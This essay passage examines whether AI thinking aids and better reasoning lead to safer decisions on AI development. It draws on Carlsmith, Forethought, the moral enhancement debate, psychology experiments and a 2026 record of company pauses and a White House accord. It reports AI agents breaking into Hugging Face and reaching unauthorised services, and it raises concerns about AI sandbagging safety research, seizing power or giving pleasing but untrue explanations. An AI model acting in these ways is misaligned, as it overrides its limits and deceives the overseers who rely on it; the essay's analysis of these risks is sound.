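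Negotiation and verification tools address institutional shortcomings, so they are the best answer to the critic who put coordination first. But they also make it easier to coordinate for harmful purposes. Forethought warns that AI companies could use them to collude against the public, and that a small group could use them to plan a coup. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt add that tools for making binding commitments could help people extort others by making their threats credible, or lead humanity to lock in choices before it is wise enough to make them.

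### Using AI labour to make AI safe

The tools above help people with decisions of many kinds. Joe Carlsmith, in *AI for AI safety*, an essay of March 2025, asks more narrowly how AI could help humanity to deal with dangerous AI. *AI for AI safety* names three abilities that this requires:

- Safety progress is the ability to develop more capable AI safely.
- Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a particular development would be.
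- Capability restraint is the ability to steer or hold back development when safety requires it.

Carlsmith expects each generation of AI to speed up the research that produces a more capable one. He wants people to set up a competing process, in which safe AI systems strengthen the three abilities, making it safe to use somewhat more capable systems, which can strengthen those abilities further. If this process stays ahead of the growth in AI capabilities, or helps people slow that growth, humanity stays in control. If AI labour speeds up capabilities research while safety research still depends on human effort, he thinks disaster is likely unless people hold development back for a long time.

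The three abilities depend on thinking to different extents. AI systems could propose ideas for alignment research, criticise them, run experiments and interpret the results, so safety progress might benefit greatly from abundant intellectual labour. It would still need computing power and some way to tell good work from bad. Risk evaluation also consists largely of thinking, but it has little use unless decision-makers believe the results. Restraint depends least on thinking. AI could help design monitors for computer chips, better export controls and inspections that protect secrets, but even an excellent treaty has no effect until governments sign it and comply with it. Carlsmith lists political will among the practical obstacles.

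He takes three other objections especially seriously. People might be unable to get good safety work out of AI systems, or to recognise it if they did. The systems might deliberately do safety research badly while doing other work well. And systems capable enough to help might also be capable enough to seize power. As he understands them, MIRI's leaders think people will need a long pause and enhanced human intelligence before they can make enough progress on alignment.

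Carlsmith replies that it would be foolish to give up on the most powerful tool available without a very serious attempt to use it. He discloses in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that he works at Anthropic and speaks only for himself. His argument is convenient for a company that builds AI systems, though he also says that restraint remains extremely important even if AI can do alignment research.

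### Getting the tools before the dangers

AI thinking aids will do little good if they arrive after the danger. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt expect the market to produce most valuable applications eventually, so they doubt that anyone could make one arrive decades sooner. They think people could bring popular applications forward by a few weeks or months, and neglected ones perhaps by years.

A few months could matter if they change the order of events. Suppose AI will be able to help terrorists design a new virus in 30 months, while a system that reliably screens DNA orders for such viruses will be ready in 33. Bringing the screening forward by four months would put it in place a month before the threat. If the screening were due two years after the threat, bringing it forward by four months would still leave the world exposed for 20 months.

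Developers can speed up a tool's development by collecting the data it needs, such as records of past mistakes, or by creating a test that shows which version works best. They can also persuade AI companies to set aside computing power for it, or make the tool easier to use. The proposal's main advantage over a pause is that one group can do much of this alone, whereas delaying a dangerous technology usually requires many groups to agree.

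Carlsmith also suggests that if people can slow AI development for only a limited time, they may do best to save that time for a "sweet spot," when AI systems can greatly improve humanity's safety but cannot yet overpower humanity, given the precautions in place. People could then use the extra time to get a great deal of help from these systems. Helping with coordination may require less capability than helping with alignment research, so it could begin sooner.

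He is unsure that humanity will get this opportunity. AI might become dangerous before it becomes useful enough, or progress might be so fast that the period when it is useful but not yet dangerous lasts only weeks. He also accepts that early restraint could make later restraint easier, because people would gain practice and build the necessary institutions. *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* (Dickens, 2026) argues against waiting. This seems right at least about the politics, because by the time AI can do most human work, the companies that own it will be richer and more people will depend on it.

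People could still build thinking aids during a pause on new models. One reader of *The Long (Self-)Correction* pointed out that new models appear every few months, before people have learned to use the old ones fully. With years of practice, even the models of mid-2026 might offer significant help. Aids that need only existing models would also fit Ord's wish for narrower and safer tools.

### Easy to build, hard to use well

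As AI takes over more of software design and coding, anyone with enough computing power may be able to produce a good thinking aid quickly. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* (2026) argues that the hard part will then be getting people to trust the right tools and making sure the tools lead them towards the truth.

AI has become so good at writing code partly because programmers can usually test whether code works. Nobody has a comparable test for philosophical arguments. A developer who rewards an AI for explanations that users find helpful may end up with one that gives satisfying explanations whether or not they are true. Forethought calls this "epistemic misalignment" and agrees with Dai that it is a crucial concern. People misled this way might, for example, hand the future to digital minds that feel nothing, or mistreat digital minds that can feel.

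Developers could use one AI system to judge the next, but errors might build up. If each system passed on 90 per cent of the previous one's errors and added none, about a third would remain after ten rounds. If errors grew by 10 per cent each round, there would be about two and a half times as many as at the start. Without an independent test, the developers might not know whether errors were falling or rising.

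Forethought's other main worry is that people will rely on a poor tool before a better one exists. The tool could then recommend itself and disparage its rivals. This danger is greatest for programs that flag misleading news stories, and smaller for forecasting, where a good record is easy to show. Another of Dai's readers feared that a few very similar AI systems would dominate public thinking. He thought moral progress depends partly on people with different blind spots correcting each other.

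Forethought suggests getting early versions of these tools into use, making their workings open to inspection and paying independent groups to test them. Inside a company or government, somebody also has to risk their reputation to introduce a new tool, so the tool must benefit that person as well as the organisation. Even if AI can make up for weak institutions, then, institutions still have to choose and check the AI.

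### Would less bad decisions be good enough?

Dai replies that his list consists of flaws that AI would struggle to fix. He left out ignorance and poor coordination, the problems that the proposed tools suit best. Forecasts might improve people's strategy and records of past claims might reduce their overconfidence, but none of these designs would make anyone want status less. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt do include AI for philosophy among their tools, but philosophy is where good answers are hardest to recognise. Dai cites "Scientist AI", a proposal for systems that explain the world without acting in it, as an example of a partial solution that people trust too much.

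The proponents claim less than this reply might suggest. Before Dai published his list, Cotton-Barratt and his colleague Rose Hadshar talked on a Forethought podcast about tools that would make civilisation's decisions "less bad". Forethought says that its decision aids "aren't sufficient on their own", and that even a world with all its proposed tools might fail.

Achieving even this modest aim could help a great deal. Suppose, for illustration, that humanity has to make ten irreversible decisions and has a 20 per cent chance of getting each one badly wrong. Its chance of getting through all ten is about 11 per cent. If thinking aids halve the risk each time, that chance rises to about 35 per cent. This would be a very large benefit, but humanity would still probably get at least one decision badly wrong.

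Even this assumes that the aids reduce every kind of error. If most of the remaining mistakes come from people who want to win and will not listen, better advice may hardly change the 20 per cent. The tools still seem well worth building, because some decision-makers are honestly unsure and others would cooperate if they could check on their rivals. But they would give humanity little reason to make those ten decisions sooner than it has to.

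## Whether better thinking leads to better conduct

A thinking aid may give a manager a better forecast or a clearer argument, but the manager still has to act on it. Philosophers have debated since 2008 whether people who think better will also behave better, mostly in work on moral enhancement, which means deliberate attempts to make people act more morally. Psychologists have tested parts of the question on seminary students, ethics professors, voters and politicians.

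### The argument that better thinking is dangerous without better motives

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu started much of the debate with a 2008 paper, *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement*, and developed their argument in a 2012 book, *Unfit for the Future*. Cognitive enhancement means making people better at thinking, for example with drugs or genetic changes. Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, quotes their argument in five steps, which run roughly as follows:

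1. People can cause great harm much more easily than they can do an equal amount of good.
2. Scientific progress, which cognitive enhancement would speed up, gives small groups and even individuals the means to harm millions.
3. Even if very few people want to do this, a huge population will contain some of them.
4. Nobody can yet improve people's morals enough to remove the danger, and nobody is likely to manage it soon.
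5. Scientific progress is therefore bad in one respect, and faster progress is worse, until someone finds an effective way to improve people's morals.

These steps depend on a theory about evolution. Savulescu says in *A Debate about Moral Enhancement* (Harris and Savulescu, 2015), the transcript of a public debate, that people evolved to care about their family, their friends and a community of about 150. They feel for one suffering person but not for a large number, and they think little about the distant future. These tendencies did little damage when people had only simple tools and could affect only their surroundings.

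With better reasoning, the man might conclude that the strangers matter as much as his neighbour, but he would still have to care enough to help them. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, Persson and Savulescu argue that a good person needs to know what is good and also have motives strong enough to overcome selfishness and favouritism. They suggest that this may be why people's morals have improved so much less than their technology since the time of Confucius, Buddha and Socrates. They therefore want research into moral bioenhancement, the use of biological means to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice. They think this could work because both traits seem to be partly inherited, but admit that the research will take time, "quite possibly too much time".

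Harris finds the first step, that doing harm is easier than doing good, "totally implausible". He points to Jasper Schuringa, a passenger who helped overpower a man trying to blow up a flight to Detroit in December 2009, and probably saved all 290 people on board. Vaccination has also saved whole populations from smallpox. Persson and Savulescu reply that most drivers could kill several people on any day by steering into a crowd, but few will ever get the chance to save as many. Schuringa could save those lives only because someone else had put them in danger. Their reply seems right about opportunities, and it matters most when a disaster would be permanent, because defenders then have to stop every attack.

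The third step creates a problem for moral enhancement as a remedy. Suppose one person in every hundred million wants to cause a catastrophe, or 80 people in a world of eight billion, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of succeeding in any year. Humanity would then have about a 45 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe for a decade. If moral enhancement halved the number of such people, the chance would rise to about 67 per cent. That would be a large benefit, but it would leave about a 33 per cent chance of catastrophe. Harris similarly objects that if a few malevolent people are enough to cause a disaster, a treatment that only reduces malevolence cannot eliminate the risk, even if everybody receives it.

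### The argument that moral improvement comes from reasoning

Harris thinks that education and better reasoning are the only methods that have been shown to improve people's morals. His case has five main premises:

1. Immoral attitudes usually contain beliefs, and people can correct false beliefs with evidence and argument.
2. Education, public disapproval and laws have already reduced racism dramatically, without any biological treatment.
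3. Nobody is likely to find a treatment precise enough to remove bad emotions and leave the good ones.
4. Incompetence, negligence and natural disasters could also cause a catastrophe, and better motives would not prevent those.
5. Holding back cognitive enhancement would cost lives that faster science could have saved.

He concludes that people should improve their thinking as fast as they can.

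The third premise is the most interesting because some emotions that lead to cruelty also serve good ends. In the public debate, Harris said that a drug to reduce aggression might leave a mother unable to defend her child. A drug to increase sympathy might make people rush to help someone in mild pain nearby and forget others in greater need far away. That would further narrow people's concern, which Persson and Savulescu want to widen. They reply that they want people to feel more sympathy when there is good reason to, and that sympathy also needs sound judgement. This aim is reasonable, but no existing drug achieves it.

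The second premise is weaker evidence for the value of reasoning than Harris needs. Laws and public disapproval can stop a landlord from turning away black tenants without changing what he thinks of them. If behaviour improved mainly because of the law, the improvement came largely from changed incentives. Harris might accept this, since he thinks racist behaviour is a bigger problem than racist belief, but his example would then be better evidence for institutions than for cleverness.

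The two sides disagree less about the fifth premise than they seem to. Harris accuses Persson and Savulescu of wanting to put cognitive enhancement on hold. They deny this, saying that science is worse "in one respect" and that researchers will need better science to find moral enhancements. Gordon and Ragonese use the same point as an objection in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, arguing that a delay would threaten the development of moral enhancement itself.

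### Knowing what is right and doing it

Harris and his opponents agree that people often fail to do what they believe they should, which philosophers call weakness of will, but they disagree about what this failure is. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, Persson and Savulescu (2016) quote Harris as saying that someone with this problem needs "something akin to 'stiffening the sinews'", not moral enhancement. They reply that stiffening the sinews can only mean strengthening a motive, and that the man who drove home from the wedding needed a stronger motive.

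Persson and Savulescu have the stronger argument here, but some weakness of will does involve thinking. A person who pays attention to the consequences of an act may find it harder to commit, and a person who cannot concentrate may act on impulse. Ritalin, a drug for attention deficit disorder, illustrates the overlap. Savulescu calls it partly a moral enhancer because it helps children control their impulses and stop hurting other children, while Harris values it more as a cognitive enhancer because it helps them learn, and both could be right. *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* (2014) also argues against Persson and Savulescu's attempt to separate the two kinds of enhancement.

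Harris's other main worry is freedom, because he thinks a good act has no moral value if the person could not have done otherwise. Persson and Savulescu answer that people with stronger moral motives would act for the same reasons as the best people do now, and that nobody thinks of the best people as robots.

They tested this worry with an imaginary computer called the God Machine. It monitors everybody's thoughts and changes the mind of anyone about to commit murder, torture or rape, but leaves people free to commit lesser wrongs such as petty theft. When Harris asked who would control it, they suggested that an elected assembly could review its rules, but that the machine should stop the assembly from ever permitting the torture of innocent people. That would protect a moral judgement almost everyone shares, but it would also be a form of lock-in, so a society that built the machine would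 have to be sure that every permanent rule was right. They do not expect anyone to build one in the foreseeable future.

Russell Powell and Allen Buchanan offer a third view, that people's circumstances matter most. Some water fleas grow armour only if they detect a predator's chemicals in the water. Powell and Buchanan suggest that people similarly become hostile to outsiders when they grow up with signs of danger, such as disease, scarcity or ethnic conflict, and become more inclusive when those signs disappear. If so, societies can improve conduct by making people safer and richer.

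Persson and Savulescu (2017), in *Moral Hard‐Wiring and Moral Enhancement*, accept much of this and say that biological means may not be the most important ones. But they think official morality now requires more than people are willing to do. For example, European Union law requires full regard for animal welfare, while farmers there breed and kill billions of animals for food. They also doubt that safety would make parents care as much about other people's children as about their own.

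If Harris is right, people who learn and reason more about ethics should behave better. If Persson and Savulescu are right, they should mostly end up with stricter opinions. If Powell and Buchanan are right, conduct should depend heavily on circumstances.

### Seminary students in a hurry

In December 1970, John Darley and Daniel Batson tested whether students at Princeton Theological Seminary would stop to help a stranger (*From Jerusalem to Jericho*, 1973). They asked each student to prepare a short talk on either jobs for seminary graduates or the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller helps a wounded man after a priest has passed him by.

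An assistant then sent each student to another building to record the talk. He told some they were late, others to go straight over, and the rest that they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, who coughed twice and groaned. The man was working for the researchers and recorded what the student did.

Of the 40 students in the analysis, 16 offered some kind of help, counting those who only told someone else about the man. The following numbers are calculated from the percentages the researchers report.

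| Condition | Students who helped | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Time to spare | 5 of 8 | 63% |
| Told to go straight over | 10 of 22 | 45% |
| Told they were late | 1 of 10 | 10% |
| Talk on the Good Samaritan | 10 of 19 | 53% |
| Talk on jobs | 6 of 21 | 29% |

Hurry had a statistically significant effect, meaning a difference this large would seldom arise by chance. The topic did not have a significant effect, and the researchers concluded that thinking about the parable "did not increase helping behavior". The students' answers to a questionnaire about their religious beliefs did not predict who helped either.

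The psychologist Anthony Greenwald questioned the conclusion about the parable in a 1975 comment, *Does the Good Samaritan parable increase helping?*, and a later online post, *Good Samaritans in experiments*, makes a similar complaint. Students who had prepared the Samaritan talk were about 1.8 times as likely to help as the others. If the topic made no difference, chance would favour the Samaritan group by this much about one time in nine. That is too often to establish an effect, but a study of 40 people could easily miss a real one. A few minutes with the parable may therefore have increased helping quite a lot, a little or not at all.

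The post also points out that the researchers ran many statistical tests. With 15 independent tests and no real effects, there is about a 54 per cent chance that at least one result will look significant. That risk and the sample of only 16 people are good reasons to ignore their finding about which religious students helped most insistently. The effect of hurry is more credible because the researchers predicted it. Its size is uncertain, though, since one more helper among the late students would have doubled that group's rate of helping.

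The experiment is mainly about time pressure, which affected students in at least two ways. Some late students seem not to have realised that the man might need help until they thought about it afterwards. For them, hurry caused a brief failure of competence. Others arrived looking anxious and had apparently decided not to stop. They were hurrying because the assistant had said that someone was waiting for them, so Darley and Batson blame a conflict between two obligations rather than callousness. A rule allowing students to arrive late if they met someone in trouble might have helped these students more than further reflection.

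### People who study ethics for a living

Ethics professors spend years reflecting on moral questions, whereas the seminary students had only minutes. *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason* (Rust and Schwitzgebel, 2014) discusses research comparing American ethicists with other philosophers and with professors in other subjects. The researchers asked the professors for their views on matters such as voting, giving to charity, keeping in touch with their mothers and answering students' emails, and then asked what they actually did. The researchers also checked some answers against records and sent test emails that appeared to come from students.

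The gap between the ethicists' views and their behaviour was clearest on eating meat. About 60 per cent of them said that regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, compared with 45 per cent of other philosophers and 19 per cent of the other professors. But 37 per cent of the ethicists said they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 33 per cent of the other philosophers and 45 per cent of the other professors. On most other questions too, the ethicists behaved much like the other two groups.

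Schönegger and Wagner (2019), in *The moral behavior of ethics professors*, repeated the research with 417 professors in German-speaking countries. According to a passage quoted in Bioethics Today's *Are ethicists more or less ethical*, the ethicists had stricter views than their colleagues but did not act better or live up to their own views more consistently. The main exception was that the ethicists were more likely than the other professors to be vegetarian.

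This seems to fit Persson and Savulescu's view, since the ethicists appear to have gained opinions without the motives to act on them, but people were not randomly assigned to become ethicists. Perhaps those who struggle to behave well are drawn to the subject and would have behaved worse without it. Most ethicists also work on theories or public policy and may seldom examine their own habits. Low response rates are another problem with surveys like these, because if conscientious people are more likely to answer, the groups may look more alike than they are. Hou, Ding and Yu (2024), in a study also called *The moral behavior of ethics professors*, contacted 4,482 professors in mainland China with the same questions and received 368 responses, about 8 per cent.

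The surveys make it hard to believe that general training in ethics reliably produces people fit to make dangerous decisions, though they do not show that moral reflection is useless.

### A class that changed what students bought

Random assignment avoids some of these problems. In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each student read an article, could watch a related video, and joined a 50-minute discussion. The researchers then collected 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants, covering 495 of the students before and after the class.

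The share of purchases of at least $4.99 that contained meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent in the group that studied meat and stayed at 52 per cent in the charity group. Afterwards, 43 per cent of the meat group agreed that eating meat from factory farms was unethical, compared with 29 per cent of the charity group. *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* repeated the exercise with new classes, and the share fell from 51 to 42 per cent. However, this study compared the students with others who had not taken the class, without random assignment.

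This is the best evidence here for Harris. An hour or two of argument changed what people did when they did not need to impress a researcher. However, the discussion may have worked partly by showing students that their classmates disapproved of meat, and the video may have worked through disgust. The setting also made it easy for a student to obey her conscience, since she only had to choose a different item from the same menu, rather than give up her career or let a rival win.

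The class changed opinions more than it changed purchases, which fits a broader pattern. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) combined 47 experiments that had changed what people intended to do. Intentions shifted by 0.66 standard deviations on average, but behaviour by only 0.36. People who reach a better conclusion tend to act on it, but only in part.

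### Skill with numbers and political bias

The students in the meat study had little reason to resist the argument beyond liking meat. People may use their intelligence differently when a conclusion threatens their political side. *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (Kahan and colleagues, 2017) tested this by giving 1,111 American adults a small table of results to interpret.

In one version, the table showed whether patients' rashes got better or worse with a new skin cream. Of those who used the cream, 223 improved and 75 got worse. Of those who did not, 107 improved and 21 got worse. The patients did better without the cream, as 84 per cent of them improved, compared with 75 per cent of those who used it. But many people see the large number 223 and conclude that the cream works. In the other version, the same numbers described whether crime rose or fell in cities that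 had banned people from carrying concealed handguns.

People who were good with numbers usually did better on the skin cream version. On the gun version, they did better mainly when the correct answer suited their politics, so the most numerate Democrats and Republicans disagreed more than the least numerate did. The researchers suggested that people accept a first impression that suits them and use their skill only when it doesn't. If so, making people better at reasoning might not make politics wiser.

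Later studies have given mixed results. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large US probability sample* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) found no such effect. It is therefore safer to conclude that skill with numbers neither reliably worsens political bias nor cures it. Both findings concern how people interpret evidence, not what they do afterwards. The experiments are relevant to motives that interfere with competence, like those of the manager who sincerely believes a fault is minor because he wants to launch.

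### Discussion under good conditions

A better setting might reduce this kind of bias. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll to find out what ordinary people would think if they had time, information and a fair discussion. The organisers survey a random sample of the public and give them balanced briefing papers. The participants then meet to talk in moderated small groups and question experts, and afterwards the organisers survey them again.

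In September 2019, more than 500 American voters spent a long weekend discussing immigration, health care and other divisive issues. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin et al., 2021) compared them with a control group who answered the same questions but did not attend. Republicans and Democrats who took part moved closer together on many of the issues that had divided them most, and came to dislike each other less.

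The results count against the idea that extra discussion only hardens people's views, but agreement does not prove that people have become wiser, because a group can converge on a mistake. Some effects on conduct may also have lasted. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin and colleagues (2024) report that participants voted differently from the control group a year later.

A deliberative poll gives participants more time, more information and a different setting at once, so its success doesn't show which of these mattered. The setting is probably important, since balanced briefing papers and a moderator stop the loudest person from taking over. The participants also had nothing to lose by changing their minds, whereas a senator might lose donors and her party's support. A later section covers experiments in which AI does some of the moderator's work.

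### Executives and officials

The people who decide how to develop powerful AI have expert staff and often have months to decide, so they should be less likely than students and volunteers to miss a danger simply because they are rushed. But they also face larger temptations, and many reached their positions because they wanted power, status or money more than other people did.

Baekgaard and colleagues (2019), in *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, asked 954 Danish politicians to interpret numerical evidence, some of it on politically sensitive questions such as whether public or private providers performed better. The politicians often misread evidence that contradicted their views. The researchers expected more evidence to eventually overcome this bias, but it made the politicians rely on their existing views even more. The experiment measured survey answers, not decisions in office, but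 it suggests that officials who receive a longer and better report may simply find more support in it for what they already believe.

The result of the class on eating meat is harder to apply to executives. A student who changed her mind gave up a hamburger, while an executive who delays a product may lose a bonus and perhaps his job. If people act on only part of what they conclude when they have little to lose, they will probably act on less of it when their pay or job is at risk.

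Executives also usually decide in groups, where the effect of a small change in each member depends on how close the group already is to a majority. Suppose a board of nine votes on whether to delay a risky launch, and a good discussion raises each member's chance of voting for delay by seven percentage points, about the size of the change in the first meat study. If each member starts at 45 per cent and they vote independently, the chance of a majority for delay rises from about 38 to 55 per cent. If each starts at 10 per cent, because they all stand to gain from the launch, it rises from about 0.1 to 1 per cent. Better thinking could therefore change the decision of a divided board, but a board whose members all have strong reasons to go ahead would almost certainly still do so unless someone changed those reasons or took the decision away from the board.

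## How AI companies and governments acted on known risks

In 2026, the leaders of AI companies and the American government had to decide whether to hold back. Few of them could claim they hadn't been warned. Amodei continued to build AI even though, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), he had said a year earlier that there was a one in four chance of its future going "really, really badly".

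The decisions of AI companies and governments offer a rough test of the views described so far. If leaders only lacked time to think, they should have become more careful when they had more of it. If they feared their rivals, they should have held back when they were well ahead or when their rivals also had to stop, and carried on otherwise. If their own motives were the problem, they should have carried on even when they had little to lose by waiting.

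| Decision in 2026 | Who could decide | Time available | Cost of holding back | What the outcome mainly favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its pledge to pause (February) | Its leaders | No fixed deadline | Falling behind rivals | Competition as the limit |
| Employees ask for a slower pace (July) | Executives, since staff could only ask | No fixed deadline | Falling behind rivals | Knowledge was not what was missing |
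| OpenAI stops some training (August and September) | Its leaders | Days or weeks after an incident | Later models | A firm can hold back alone for a short time |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Its leaders | Shortly before a planned October release | A new product to sell | The same |
| President Trump rejects a slowdown (September) | The president and Congress | No fixed deadline | In his view, losing to China | Rivalry between states, or disbelief in the danger |
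| Anthropic delays its next model (November) | Its leaders | No fixed deadline | Part of its lead | A firm can hold back alone, but less than it wants everyone to |

### A promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the company's rules for matching stronger safeguards to more capable models. It used to include a pledge to pause development if the safeguards were not good enough. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

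The company's reason was that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones set the pace. In November, Amodei set out the strategy behind this, a "Race to the Top" in which Anthropic shows that responsible practices are possible and its rivals copy them to attract staff and customers. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. The method works best for the leading company, but he admits that leading also speeds up the whole field.

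If three companies are within two months of each other and all follow the new rule, none has a significant lead, so none has to stop, however dangerous its models become. Yet all three might have been glad to stop together. Anthropic's reason was about its rivals, not that the danger had passed, so the case favours the institutional view.

It also fits a less flattering explanation. A pledge to pause requires nothing of a company until models become dangerous enough to trigger it, and a company may promise sincerely in the early years and later find that it wants to win more than it wants to keep its word. One way to distinguish the two explanations is to see whether the company supports a rule that would bind everyone. Amodei supports such a rule, and UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that he thinks only a law can make all the companies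 comply. But he risked little by asking for such a law while the president opposed it. Tech Trenches' sceptical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* describes a slowdown pledge Anthropic made in June 2026 as "a pledge that never has to be kept". The pledge applied only if every rival did the same.

### The people who build the systems

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They knew as much about the systems as anyone and had thought about the dangers enough to sign a public appeal, but they had no power to delay a training run. Their letter is evidence that people inside the companies had time to notice the problem.

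Staff have some influence because companies compete to hire them. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) links OpenAI's more cautious mood in September to warnings from former researchers, resignations and security failures. Amodei's story about recruits is another example of this influence. If enough engineers refuse to work for a reckless company, even an executive who cares only about winning has a reason to slow down. But the letter came out in the same month as a serious incident at OpenAI, so nobody can say how much of the later caution the letter caused.

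### OpenAI stops, starts and stops again

In that incident, OpenAI was testing the abilities of a large group of its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. On 18 August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI described it as a two-week pause and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August.

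At the start of September, OpenAI launched a new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. Siddiqui reports that people used it so heavily that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Later that month, an agent in training reached an outside service it should not have been able to reach. OpenAI then paused training for the second time in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet.

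OpenAI also halted the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* says that OpenAI's own researchers had raised concerns, and that it had to balance the model's abilities against its unauthorised behaviour.

These decisions are the best evidence against a simple version of the competition view, in which no company can stop unless the others do. OpenAI stopped first, with no promise from its rivals. In its November statement, OpenAI said that the September pause had seriously hurt its competitive position, and that it had to make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. A company that cared only about being first would probably have kept GPT-6.1 Astra on schedule.

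Still, each pause followed an incident. Researchers had warned for years that AI agents might act against instructions, but training stopped only after a specific failure. People may simply find a concrete event more convincing than a forecast, which would be a competence shortcoming that experience can correct. An incident also changes the incentives, because questions from customers, staff and officials make it harder to carry on. OpenAI's leaders may have learned from the incidents, or they may have responded to this pressure. Under either explanation, a pause would end once the immediate fault was fixed, and both pauses were short.

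KTVU lists similar break-ins by models from Anthropic, Meta and Google, all during tests of what the models could do. Anthropic found its cases by reviewing 141,000 past test runs. Google's happened in May, but the company disclosed them only in September, after a newspaper asked about them. The break-ins look like ordinary engineering mistakes, which companies can learn from as aircraft designers do. Google's four-month delay is harder to attribute to a lack of knowledge, though the company may have had legal or security reasons to wait, and outsiders cannot tell why it waited.

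### "An extra year or two"

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called in September for the whole industry to slow down. Two things had changed his mind. AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The Hugging Face incident had also persuaded him that a more capable group of agents with the same disregard for instructions could do catastrophic damage. He thought agents that could do far more damage might be only 6 to 12 months away, and urged every company to act as if the incident had happened to it.

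Amodei also addressed Dai's July question about what a pause would be for. When people proposed one in 2023, he thought it made little sense, because models then were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Studying them to learn about the dangers of later models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026, models misbehaved in ways that researchers could examine. He believed that if slowing down gained "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability, researchers could greatly reduce the risk by using that time for alignment. The public would also have more time to decide how it wanted people to use AI.

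Amodei therefore also wants more time, though far less than Ord does. He assumes that the people who use the extra time are already good enough to use it well, an assumption Dai rejects.

The essay sets out a plan in three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators roughly the access that an employee has, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress.
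3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Amodei warned that some forms of the second would be legally difficult without help from governments, presumably because the law usually forbids competitors to agree on how fast they will release products. A rule that protects customers from cartels may therefore also stop two worried companies from agreeing to be careful, which is a purely institutional shortcoming.

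Other leaders also seemed willing to slow down. Siddiqui reports that Altman had already discussed a voluntary pause with rival laboratories at a staff meeting, though agreement looked difficult. When Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, supported a slowdown too. For a few days, three of the main competitors were saying in public that they would rather slow down together. Competitors often make such statements, and these were only partly believable. But they are what the institutional view predicts, and they moved the decision to the one body that could have bound all the companies.

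### The president's answer

President Trump rejected calls for an AI slowdown within two days. He told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins, according to Stanciuc's *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (2026). NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) adds that he thought the warnings were exaggerated and blamed "negative forces" for them. When people asked about guardrails, he replied that the country needed only a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026).

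*Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) attributes Trump's refusal mainly to rivalry with China, which would make this the same kind of race between states as between companies. The Associated Press adds that he sees AI as an engine of the American stock market. But he said that the danger was not real. If he believed that, he lacked knowledge that company leaders had been trying to give him in public. He may also have found it easy to believe because he wanted the growth, like the manager who wanted to launch. The record cannot settle which it was, even if it included his own account of his motives.

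The public was more worried than Trump was. IBTimes UK's *Bill O'Reilly Says Trump Is 'Not Scared' of AI* (2026) cites a late September survey of 2,140 American adults, in which 64 per cent said that AI was developing too quickly and about eight in ten said that keeping it under human control was an important task for government. Some 67 per cent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. Respondents might feel differently if a slowdown cost them money, but the refusal is still hard to blame on public indifference.

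On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company promised four layers of control:

- monitoring of its models for dangerous abilities and unauthorised behaviour
- an internal team to check that the monitoring works
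- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board to receive the reports and see that problems are fixed.

The accord is voluntary and puts no limit on the speed of AI development. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it sets up no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose who examines it and, to a large extent, how.

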